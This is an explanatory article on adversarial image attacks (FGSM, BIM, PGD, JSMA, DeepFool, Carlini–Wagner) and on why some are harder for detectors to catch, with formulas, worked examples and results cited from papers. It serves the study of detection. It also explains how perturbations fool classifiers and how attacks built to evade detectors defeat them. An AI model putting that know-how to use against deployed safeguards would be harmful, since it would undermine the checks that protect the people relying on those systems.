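# Why small-perturbation adversarial examples are often harder to detect than FGSM examples

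## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are images. In a well-known demonstration, the neural network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Early attempts to build networks that would classify such images correctly mostly failed, and some researchers turned to the task of building a separate detector that flags altered images, which sounds easier and leaves the classifier unchanged.

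Some attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), change an image by a fixed amount in one step, while others, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The common claim that the smallest changes are also the hardest to detect is true for some detectors and false for others, depending on what each attack changes and what each detector measures.

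### The classifier and its decision boundary

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers: one per pixel for a grey picture, three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each number to lie between 0 and 1 and write the network as a chain of functions, with the rightmost acting first:

F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₂ ∘ F₁

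Each Fᵢ is a layer. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. The values computed by the layers between input and output are called hidden activations.

The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Softmax never changes the order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

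Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. Regions of different classes meet at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit. An image deep inside the "panda" region can change more than one near the boundary and still be classified as a panda.

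Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call x′ an adversarial version of x if the distance between the two is below some small limit ε and their predicted classes differ. The perturbation is r = x′ − x. The two images lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so the distance from x to the nearest boundary sets the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the predicted class. An attack may stop just past that boundary or go well beyond it, and the choice affects several detectors.

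An attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success, or targeted at a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks tend to need larger perturbations because the nearest decision boundary may lead to a class other than the target. Published comparisons differ in which type of attack they use, which is one reason to be careful when comparing numbers from different papers.

### Three sizes for one perturbation

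Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in three ways. L0 size is the number of values changed, L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and L∞ size is the largest change to any one value.

For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. One attacker shifts every pixel up or down by 0.1, to get 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Another changes only the second pixel, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7.

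| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | 4 | √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel shifted by 0.2 | 1 | √(0.2²) = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The change to every pixel and the change to one pixel are the same size by L2. The change to every pixel is half as large by L∞ and four times as large by L0. An attack that minimises one of these measures can therefore produce a perturbation that is large by another. Carlini and Wagner also caution that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

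Papers differ in how they report L0 and L∞ sizes. For colour images, some count a pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values has changed, while others count each changed value separately. Many papers state L∞ limits on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, so a limit of "16" means 16/255, or about 0.063 on the 0–1 scale.

### What a detector takes in and returns

A detector computes a score for each incoming image and compares it with a threshold. If the score falls on the suspicious side, the system rejects the image or passes it to a person. Either high or low scores can count as suspicious, depending on the detector's convention. *Unity is strength*, a 2021 paper that combines three detectors, notes that two of them give adversarial images low scores and the third gives them high scores. It keeps track of these directions without reversing any of the scores.

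A detector can take its input from any stage between the image and the classifier's output. Some detectors work on the image itself. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested one that reduces each image to 18 summary statistics, of the kind engineers use to judge image quality, and looks for values that natural photographs rarely have. Detectors of this kind don't need access to the classifier when they run.

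Other detectors use the classifier's hidden activations, for instance through a small second network attached to one of its layers. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the results of such detectors varied with the layer and the attack, and none worked for all attacks.

A detector can also use the network's output. Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, compare the network's output for an image with its output for a coarsened copy. Checking only the output for the image itself takes less computation, but an attack can easily evade this check without being designed to, because a successful attack may well produce a confident prediction. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, give this as a reason to look beyond the final answer.

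Some detectors train on both clean and adversarial images, while others train only on clean images and flag images that deviate from what they learned. A detector trained on adversarial images may do well on the attack in its training set and poorly on another, so a low detection rate can reflect the training set as much as the attack.

Most of the measurements come from four collections of images:

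- MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks.
- SVHN holds about 99,000 colour images of single digits, cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet is a much harder collection of larger photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

MNIST is the easiest of these datasets and the least reliable guide to how well a detector works. Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They found that methods originally tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10, where some could not detect even FGSM examples.

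### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores five clean images at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five attacked images at 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, where a higher score is more suspicious. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

| Flag scores above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
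|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 8.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The detector is the same in every row, yet its detection rate could accurately be reported as 100%, 80% or 40%. A detector that flags everything also reaches 100%, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a detector trained to separate clean images from attacked ones caught 70% of the attacked images but also flagged 40% of the clean ones.

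Adversarial images are presumably rare in practice, so false alarms matter more there than in the laboratory. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches 9 of them but also flags about 500 harmless images, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, an interpretation that *RAID* (2020) also uses. In the example there are 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The attacked image with score 4 scores higher than three clean images, those with 6 and 7 score higher than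 four each, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The attacked image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector can have a decent AUROC and still be useless in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would choose. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested their detector on CIFAR-10 with attacks built to evade it as well as fool the classifier. Against a Carlini–Wagner-style attack, the AUROC was 64.5%, which is better than guessing. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught only 2.7% of the attacked images, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all images at random.

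Researchers often set the detection threshold using only clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, sets a target false-positive rate of 2% on clean images, then tests the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. This makes attacks easy to compare because the false-positive rate stays the same across them.

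A detector's false-positive rate varies when researchers retrain the detector for each attack. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, one detector based on distances to nearest neighbours caught 81% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. It caught 65% of Carlini–Wagner images, with a false-positive rate of 20.6%. The detection rates alone therefore understate how much worse the detector did on Carlini–Wagner.

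The detection rates in that comparison also count only attacked images that fooled the classifier. Excluding failed attacks is sensible because they pose no threat, but it means the rates don't measure how often each attack succeeds.

### What the comparison covers

The claim that small-perturbation examples are often harder to detect concerns detector-unaware attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier and tries to fool it without considering any detector. Any trace such an attack leaves is a by-product of how it fools the classifier, so we can learn about the attacks themselves from differences in detection. These attacks are a weak test of security, though, because detectors do much worse when the attacker also targets them, as Carlini and Wagner found for all ten detectors they studied.

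Even among attacks that don't take the detector into account, which one is harder to detect depends on the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran FGSM, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, and the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner against the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector that uses image statistics caught 99.9% of the FGSM images and 27.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images, at a false-positive rate of 6.6%. This fits the common claim that small-perturbation examples are harder to detect. But feature squeezing, which checks whether the network's output shifts when the image is simplified, caught fewer of the FGSM images (35.3%) than of the Carlini–Wagner images (56.2%), at a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

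The first of those results calls for caution because the image-statistics detector was trained on images from PGD, an iterative relative of FGSM, which gave it an advantage on perturbations that resemble PGD's. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect it would improve with other attacks in its training set. Such an advantage can't explain the reversal under feature squeezing, because that detector sets its threshold without adversarial images.

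More recent work also suggests that FGSM examples are not always the easiest to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and FGSM has the lowest, at 88.0%, compared with 98.2% for PGD. None of the four is a minimum-perturbation attack, so the result does not show how detectable Carlini–Wagner examples would have been. But the ranking of attacks depends on the detector, so any claim that one attack is harder to detect needs to specify the detector.

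## How each attack builds its perturbation

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The gradient used in an attack lists, for each number in the image, how fast some output of the network rises when that number rises slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for a given set of images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient.

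An attack also needs a single quantity to raise or lower. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives a class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 84%, the loss is 0.17, and if it gives 4%, the loss is 3.2. Raising the loss for the correct class therefore lowers that class's probability.

FGSM and its iterative variants, BIM and PGD, are designed to raise the loss as far as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong class. JSMA combines elements of both approaches, since it stops as soon as it reaches a chosen class but also caps the number of pixels it may change.

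### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1. Suppose three entries of the gradient are 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the corresponding image values by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. It changes the first two values by the same amount, even though the first has 45 times as much influence on the loss.

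The formula follows from treating the network as linear. If a linear model outputs w · x, a perturbation r changes the output by w · r. When no entry of r may exceed ε in absolute value, the largest increase comes from setting each entry to ε times the sign of its weight. If x has n values and the average absolute weight is m, the output rises by εmn, which grows with the number of values even when ε stays fixed. For example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If ε were 0.007 and m were 0.01, each value would add only 0.00007 to the output on average, but together they would add about 19.

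For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class, which raises that class's probability. In either version, the attacker then clips the result to the valid range of pixel values, as Wiyatno and colleagues note, so a pixel that is already white can't become brighter.

FGSM takes one step, whose size ε the attacker chooses in advance, and stops whether or not the predicted class has changed. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. No class can have a probability above 50% at a decision boundary, so the typical misclassified image was well past the boundary.

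Other one-step attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a version that divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign. Influential pixels then change more than unimportant ones, which suits an attacker who wants to keep the perturbation's L2 norm small.

### BIM and PGD

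The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as follows:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

After each step, Clip keeps every value within ε of its original and inside the valid range. The attack computes a new gradient at each xₖ, so its direction can change between steps. On the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. An ε of 8 gives 10 steps and an ε of 16 gives 20, so a value can move the full ε with a few steps to spare.

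Because the direction can change between steps, a BIM perturbation can hold a range of values, while an FGSM perturbation consists almost entirely of +ε and −ε. For example, with ε = 8, a pixel value that moves up by 1 in six steps and down by 1 in four ends 2 above its original. FGSM would have moved it by the full 8.

The original version of BIM runs for a set number of steps without checking the predicted class, and Kurakin and colleagues stress that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. They also describe a targeted version, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image. They chose this target to avoid trivial errors on ImageNet, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

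Feinman et al. (2017) split BIM into two versions in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the point where misclassification usually happens. Both use the same update, so comparing them isolates the effect of going further past the decision boundary.

The extra steps did not fool the classifier more often. Both versions reduced its accuracy to 0.57% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and SVHN. But on CIFAR-10, the BIM-B perturbations had more than four times the L2 norm of the other version's. A detection result for "BIM" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the stopping rule, because the name covers both images that barely cross the boundary and images far beyond it.

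Projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to BIM-B. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where Π projects the image back into the allowed region. For an L∞ limit, projecting just means clipping each value, as in BIM. The main difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can restart it from many such points. FGSM amounts to a single step of the same scheme, from the original image and with the step size equal to the limit.

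In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they used between 7 and 100 steps. They then restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Many quite different perturbations of one image can therefore raise the loss by about the same amount.

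PGD limits the size of a perturbation but does not otherwise minimize it. After the predicted class changes, further steps continue to raise the loss where possible, which usually increases the network's confidence in the wrong class.

### JSMA

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which aims to change few pixels, with little restriction on how much each one changes. The attack first computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. These derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, which has 7,840 entries for ten classes and a 784-pixel MNIST image.

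From this table, the attack computes two quantities for each pixel i, where t is the target class:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j other than t

For each pixel, a is how fast the target class's output rises as the pixel brightens, and b is how fast the other outputs rise in total. A pixel is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its saliency is then a · |b|. Otherwise its saliency is zero.

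Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so the attack adds the values of pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, meet both and give a saliency of about 26.6.

At each step, JSMA picks the pair of pixels with the highest saliency, changes both by θ and recomputes the table. Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1 in their first experiments. On the 0–1 scale, this turns a chosen pixel fully white in one step, and the attack then removes it from the candidates. A JSMA perturbation can therefore have a small L0 size and an L∞ size close to the maximum.

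The attack stops when the classifier predicts the target class, when it reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels, or when no candidates are left. The attacker sets the cap as a percentage of the image. A cap of 10% on an MNIST image allows 39 steps of two pixels each.

JSMA never undoes a change that later turns out to be unnecessary, so it may change more pixels than necessary. Searching all pairs of pixels also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step on an ImageNet image would take about 2³⁶ operations, and they count the attack as failing on that dataset.

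### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w · x + b and picks the class by the sign of f. The decision boundary is then flat, and the shortest route to it is perpendicular:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Each pixel changes in proportion to its weight.

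A neural network isn't linear, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, and then repeats the calculation from the new point. With more than two classes, it first estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class k:

|fₖ − f_original| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_original‖₂

DeepFool steps towards the class whose decision boundary it estimates to be nearest. It is an untargeted attack, since the geometry around the image determines which wrong class the image ends up in.

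DeepFool has no preset limit on perturbation size. It stops when the predicted class changes, which took fewer than three steps in the original experiments. The steps can converge to a point exactly on the decision boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest possible perturbation, though they believe it usually comes close.

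DeepFool also has an L∞ version, and for the linear classifier its step is

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is FGSM's direction. The difference is that DeepFool calculates how far to go for each image, whereas FGSM uses whatever ε the attacker has chosen.

### Carlini–Wagner

The problem that Carlini and Wagner set out to solve is to find the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier predict a target class t, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The condition on the predicted class is hard for an optimisation algorithm to handle directly. They replace it with a penalty, which gives an objective with two terms:

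minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second measures how far the image still is from the target class, and the constant c sets how much this counts. For f, Carlini and Wagner use the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the target is the second class, the difference is 4 − 2 = 2, so f is 2. The attack can lower f by raising the second logit or reducing the first. The difference is zero when the two logits are equal and negative when the target's is larger, but f can't fall below −κ.

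The confidence parameter κ therefore sets how far the target class must lead before the second term stops rewarding a larger lead. With κ = 0, this happens at the tie, and the first term pulls the image back towards the original, so the result sits almost exactly on the boundary. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the target leads by 5 logits, which makes it about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call images made with κ = 0 low-confidence adversarial examples and those made with a larger κ high-confidence ones. Raising κ makes the perturbation larger but the error more stable, which matters for detectors that check the stability of a prediction.

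Using logits instead of probabilities makes a considerable difference. For a confident classifier, the target's probability starts close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image until it nears the boundary, where it responds strongly. For one probability-based objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial one, so no single value of c can balance the two terms at both images. The target's logit changed almost linearly between the original and adversarial images, with a correlation above 0.9. Among the seven objectives they tried, the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as the best.

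Even with logits, the right c differs from image to image. If c is too small, the size term dominates and the predicted class doesn't change. If c is too large, the size term has little effect on the first few steps towards the target, and the search can end at a worse solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger.

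Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. For 70% of images, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and for 98% it was within 30%.

This search makes the attack slow. The original version tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each, so one image could take 200,000 gradient computations where FGSM takes one. Later users often run a shorter version. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020), for instance, used 10 values of c with 500 steps each, after checking that more steps did not reduce the L2 size. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as the more powerful benchmark that needs more computation, and FGSM as the fast option.

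Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value of the altered image as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and search over u. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and the optimiser doesn't need to clip it. Image files store only 256 levels per value, so the attacker has to round the result at the end. Rounding changes each value by at most 1/510, but this can be enough to weaken a Carlini–Wagner attack. Where necessary, Carlini and Wagner restore the attack by adjusting one pixel at a time. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1.

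The attack also has L0 and L∞ versions. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats until the L2 attack fails. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. The L∞ version penalises every change larger than a threshold τ, because if only the largest change is penalised, the optimiser shrinks it while another grows to take its place. Whenever all changes fall below τ, the attack reduces τ by 10% and tries again.

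### Why FGSM perturbations are larger: an example with four pixels

Consider a linear classifier with four pixels and two classes. Its score is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's, the weights of the score are (3, 1, 1, 1), and the image has a score of 0.6. The predicted class changes when the score falls below zero. Lowering a pixel by some amount reduces the score by that amount times its weight, so an attack has to reduce the four pixels by enough to remove 0.6. (All four start bright enough that clipping plays no part.)

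| Perturbation | Change to each pixel | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with ε = 0.3 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| FGSM with the smallest working ε | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Smallest L2 change | −0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 4 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First pixel only | −0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A final score of zero means that the image is on the boundary, and a tiny further change would push it over.

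DeepFool's formula gives the smallest L2 change. The weight vector has length √(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √12, so the distance to the boundary is 0.6/√12 = 0.173. FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves the score by 0.3 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.8, three times the 0.6 needed. Its perturbation has an L2 size of 0.6, about 3.5 times the minimum.

Most of the excess comes from the fixed budget. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is 0.1, so an attacker who uses 0.3 makes the perturbation three times as long as necessary in that direction. The remaining factor of about 1.15 (0.2/0.173) comes from moving every pixel equally. The first pixel has three times the influence of the others, so an attacker minimising L2 moves it three times as far as the others.

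For a linear model with n inputs, the second factor is √n · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁. It equals 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value, and approaches √(π/2), or about 1.25, for many weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. It is large only when a few weights are much larger than the rest, and it cannot exceed √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Unless the gradient is that uneven, changing every pixel equally accounts for little of FGSM's extra L2 size. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an attacker can search for a smaller ε after FGSM succeeds, but the result may still not be minimal because the search stays on the line set by the gradient's signs.

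The first factor depends on the image as well as on ε. With the same classifier and ε = 0.3, an image with a score of 0.3 gets six times the perturbation it needs, and one with a score of 1.8 gets exactly enough. The attack fails on an image with a score of 2.4. Using a single ε for a whole dataset therefore moves images to very different distances past the boundary, and the images that were easiest to fool go furthest.

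Published comparisons of perturbation size depend on how the researchers chose ε for FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave each network the smallest single ε that fooled it on 90% of images, so most images were perturbed more than necessary. The average L2 gap they report, about fivefold, includes this excess. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest working ε for each image, which removes the excess caused by a fixed ε. Detection papers usually fix ε, so their FGSM images include the full excess.

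The four-pixel classifier also shows how c and κ work in the Carlini–Wagner attack. With κ = 0 and c = 0.05, the objective is smallest at a perturbation of length 0.087, which moves the score only halfway to zero. At c = 0.1, the perturbation reaches the boundary, with a length of 0.173. Raising c further doesn't change the perturbation here because f is already at its minimum, but in a real network it can disrupt the search.

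With κ set to 1.2, the Carlini–Wagner attack ends at a score of −1.2, the same as FGSM with ε = 0.3. Its perturbation then has an L2 size of 1.8/√12 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for FGSM, so FGSM's is only 1.15 times as large. In this example, FGSM's perturbation is large mainly because it moves the image further past the boundary than necessary, and a minimum-perturbation attack with a high κ would also do this.

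### What curvature adds

In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step along it works as well as many. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, but its gradient changes whenever a unit switches on or off, and these changes add up over longer distances. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so its step doesn't account for them.

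In the earlier example, the linear classifier's score along FGSM's direction is 0.6 − 6ε. Adding an ε² term makes the score curve but doesn't change the gradient at the original input, so FGSM would produce the same perturbation in all four cases below.

| Score along the line | Where it reaches zero | Score at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − 6ε | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 − 6ε − 10ε² | 0.087 | −2.1 |
| 0.6 − 6ε + 10ε² | 0.127, and again at 0.473 | −0.3 |
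| 0.6 − 6ε + 20ε² | Never | 0.6 |

If the score bends downwards, FGSM overshoots by more than the linear estimate. If it bends gently upwards, the image crosses the boundary at a larger ε than estimated, and crosses back if ε exceeds 0.473. If it bends upwards more strongly, no ε takes the image across the boundary along this line, though a perturbation in another direction may well do so.

Iterative attacks correct for this by recomputing the gradient after each step. If DeepFool can move only along the third of these lines, its first step reaches 0.1, where the score is still slightly positive. The slope is gentler there, and the next two steps reach 0.125 and 0.1268, just short of the crossing. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 then moves the image across the boundary. In a full image, the new gradient can also point in a new direction, which helps in cases like the fourth line.

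In experiments, a single step often fails to fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with FGSM against the Inception v3 network. Even the smallest ε halved the network's accuracy, but raising ε to 32 on the 0–255 scale lowered it little further. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable even to people. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites error rates of about 63–69% for FGSM on ImageNet with ε from 2 to 32. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image, however large they made ε.

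Carlini and Wagner's comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of recomputing the gradient, because they searched for the smallest working ε for each attack, FGSM and its iterative version. With randomly chosen target classes on CIFAR-10, FGSM reached the target for 51% of images and the iterative version for all of them. For the easiest target class, both nearly always succeeded, but the iterative version's average ε was only about half as large. A two-class linear model would have no such gap, because FGSM's direction is already the best one for L∞. Having ten classes may account for some of the gap, because the loss gradient mixes the influence of all of them, but recomputing the gradient also helps with this problem.

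Mądry and colleagues found that the perturbations PGD produced aligned less with the starting gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew. Some pointed partly against the gradient, in a direction where the loss would at first have fallen. FGSM can't find such perturbations. The linear approximation of the loss is therefore most accurate for the smallest perturbations, and FGSM usually takes a larger step.

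### The attacks compared

The last column below gives the expected position of a successful image under each attack's own rules. The Carlini–Wagner rows describe the L2 version.

| Attack | Size measure | Number of steps | Stopping rule | Expected distance past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞, set to ε | 1 | Stops after the step, successful or not | Varies by image, often large |
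| BIM-A | L∞, at most ε | As many as needed | First misclassification | Less than one small step |
| BIM-B | L∞, at most ε | Fixed, well beyond the first misclassification | End of the set number | Large |
| PGD | L∞, at most ε | Fixed, for example 7 to 100 | End of the set number | Large |
| JSMA | L0, up to a cap | Two pixels per step | Target class reached, cap reached or no pixels left | At most the effect of the last two pixels |
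| DeepFool | L2, minimised (L∞ version available) | Usually fewer than 3 | First change of class, then multiplied by 1.02 | Small, about 2% of the perturbation's length if the steps converge on the boundary |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | L2, minimised | Thousands, repeated for each c | End of the search for c, keeping the smallest success | Almost none |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ > 0 | L2, minimised for the chosen κ | Thousands, repeated for each c | End of the search for c, keeping the smallest success | Enough for a lead of about κ logits |

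## How large the perturbations are and what trace they leave in the image

An attack's stopping rule suggests how far past the decision boundary an image should end up, but a detector that works on the image responds to changes in the pixels. Published perturbation sizes need some conversion to be comparable, because papers use different measures and datasets with different image dimensions.

### From ε to L2 size

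If an attack shifts each of an image's n values by exactly ε, the L2 size of the perturbation is

‖r‖₂ = √(n · ε²) = ε√n

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and √n is about 55.4. If every value changes by the common limit of 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 size of about 1.74. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same limit gives 12.2, although each value still moves by 8 grey levels (steps on the 0–255 scale, which apply to each colour separately). Dividing the L2 size by √n gives the root-mean-square change, a measure of the typical change per value that can be compared across datasets.

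The formula assumes that no pixel value hits the end of its range. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran eleven attacks on 100 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their FGSM limit on MNIST was about 0.3, which should give an L2 size of 8.4, but the average was 5.9. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and FGSM can't make a black pixel darker, so 44% of the pixels didn't change. On CIFAR-10, where few values sit at the extremes, a limit of 4/255 should give 0.87, and they measured 0.863.

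### Measured sizes

Feinman and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and attacked only images that the classifier had originally got right. These are their average L2 sizes:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 2.74 | 7.08 |
| BIM-A | 2.62 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| BIM-B | 5.37 | 2.14 | 6.56 |
| JSMA | 5.00 | 3.45 | 2.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L0 version) | 4.71 | 2.70 | 2.37 |

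FGSM's perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an L2 size of 2.74, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels. On SVHN they corresponded to about 33 grey levels, which is a lot of noise. BIM-A's perturbations were less than a fifth of the L2 size of FGSM's on CIFAR-10 and less than an eighth on SVHN.

Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the number of changed pixels low but lets each one change a great deal. As a result, its L2 size on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as FGSM's, although the attack is known for small perturbations. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the squared L2 size, so an L2 size of 2.70 is equivalent to about seven complete switches, and JSMA's 3.45 to about twelve. The detection scores that Feinman and colleagues report for Carlini–Wagner are therefore for perturbations that are not small in L2.

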